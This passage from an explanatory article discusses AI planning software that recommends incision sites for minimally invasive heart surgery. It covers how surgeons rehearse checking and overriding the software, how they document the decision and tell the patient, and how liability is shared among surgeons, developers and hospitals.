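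- The camera goes in first, and the surgeon uses the needle test described earlier to confirm the site from inside the chest.
- The team agrees beforehand what would make the surgeon switch to the fourth space, such as a diaphragm that rises to the level of the needle.
- The drapes leave the breastbone uncovered, and the saw, open-surgery instruments and blood are ready. If neither space gives an adequate view, the surgeon converts before stopping the heart instead of struggling while the aorta is clamped.

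Teams can rehearse checking and overriding a recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* recommends simulations with wrong prompts, emergency conversion and disagreements between the algorithm and what the surgeon finds. A simple exercise would be to shift the rib labels by one on an old scan and see whether the team catches the error during its check.

### What to document and what to tell the patient

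Someone who wasn't there should be able to understand the decision from the patient's record. For this patient, it might read: "Surgeon's plan, recorded first: fifth space, fourth acceptable. Planner: fourth, changing to fifth with a 3.3° tilt. Second surgeon: either, fifth preferred. Plan: fifth, with fourth and sternotomy prepared." The surgeon should attach an image of the recommended site. The hospital's monitoring records already cover the software version, the space used and the exposure.

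Leivaditis and colleagues recommend documenting the reason whenever the final decision differs materially from the AI's recommendation. Surgeons should also give reasons for agreeing, because requiring reasons only for overrides would give busy surgeons an incentive to agree. Sánchez cites an opinion article by Daniel Sokol, who advises doctors to be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation without relying on the fact that the system produced it.

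How much to tell the patient depends on how much the software influences the decision. In a survey of 1,000 people that Leivaditis and colleagues cite, respondents considered information about AI more important when the doctor's decision involved AI. Software that only draws the ribs may need no separate discussion, but a program that recommends where to cut, or advises against a small incision, affects choices the patient has to agree to.

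*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a society of American surgeons, says the surgeon should explain to the patient what the AI does, its particular risks, how the surgeon checks and overrides it, what care would be like without it, and the surgeon's own training with it. A surgeon who disagrees with the recommendation could say, "A computer program measured your scan and suggested one gap between your ribs. I prefer the next one down, and we've prepared for both. If neither gives me a safe view, I'll open your breastbone." The surgeon should add that nobody has shown that such programs improve the results of heart surgery.

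### Who answers for the decision

Responsibility for following a recommendation lies with the surgeon, though it is sometimes shared with others. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, a surgeon can be found negligent for following a flawed recommendation that a reasonably careful surgeon would have recognised as wrong. They note that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty diagnostic software, although there are few precedents for surgical AI. The law also differs between countries.

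Developers can be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or failing to warn users about known limits. Hospitals can be liable if they use unsuitable software, neglect updates or keep using a system that performs badly.

Suppose a planner misnumbers the ribs because the scan cut off the top of the chest, and the surgeon enters the wrong space between the ribs. If the manufacturer knew of this fault and didn't warn anyone, it could bear much of the responsibility. If it warned the hospital, but the hospital kept using such scans, the hospital's share would grow. In either case, a surgeon who skipped the independent rib count could still be liable.

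Clinicians and the public divide the blame for errors made with AI in roughly similar ways. In a survey that Leivaditis and colleagues cite, 66.0% of the American public and 57.3% of physicians held the doctor responsible. Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the software's vendor liable (43.8% against 32.9%) and to blame the healthcare organisation (29.2% against 22.6%).

Fear of blame can distort the decision to accept or override a recommendation. Two of the nine radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled by the possible legal consequences to follow up an AI finding they doubted. A surgeon might similarly accept a doubtful incision site to avoid having a rejected recommendation on record. But neither following nor rejecting the software is a reliable defence. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which the public did not treat clinicians more leniently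 for rejecting AI advice to depart from standard care. Recording a reason based on the patient's anatomy is more useful to the surgeon than always agreeing or always overriding.

Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor in a patient's care. Vendors can include contract terms that limit their own liability or shift costs to the hospital, so the contract may determine who pays before any court does. A hospital should read those terms before it buys a planner and explain them to its surgeons.
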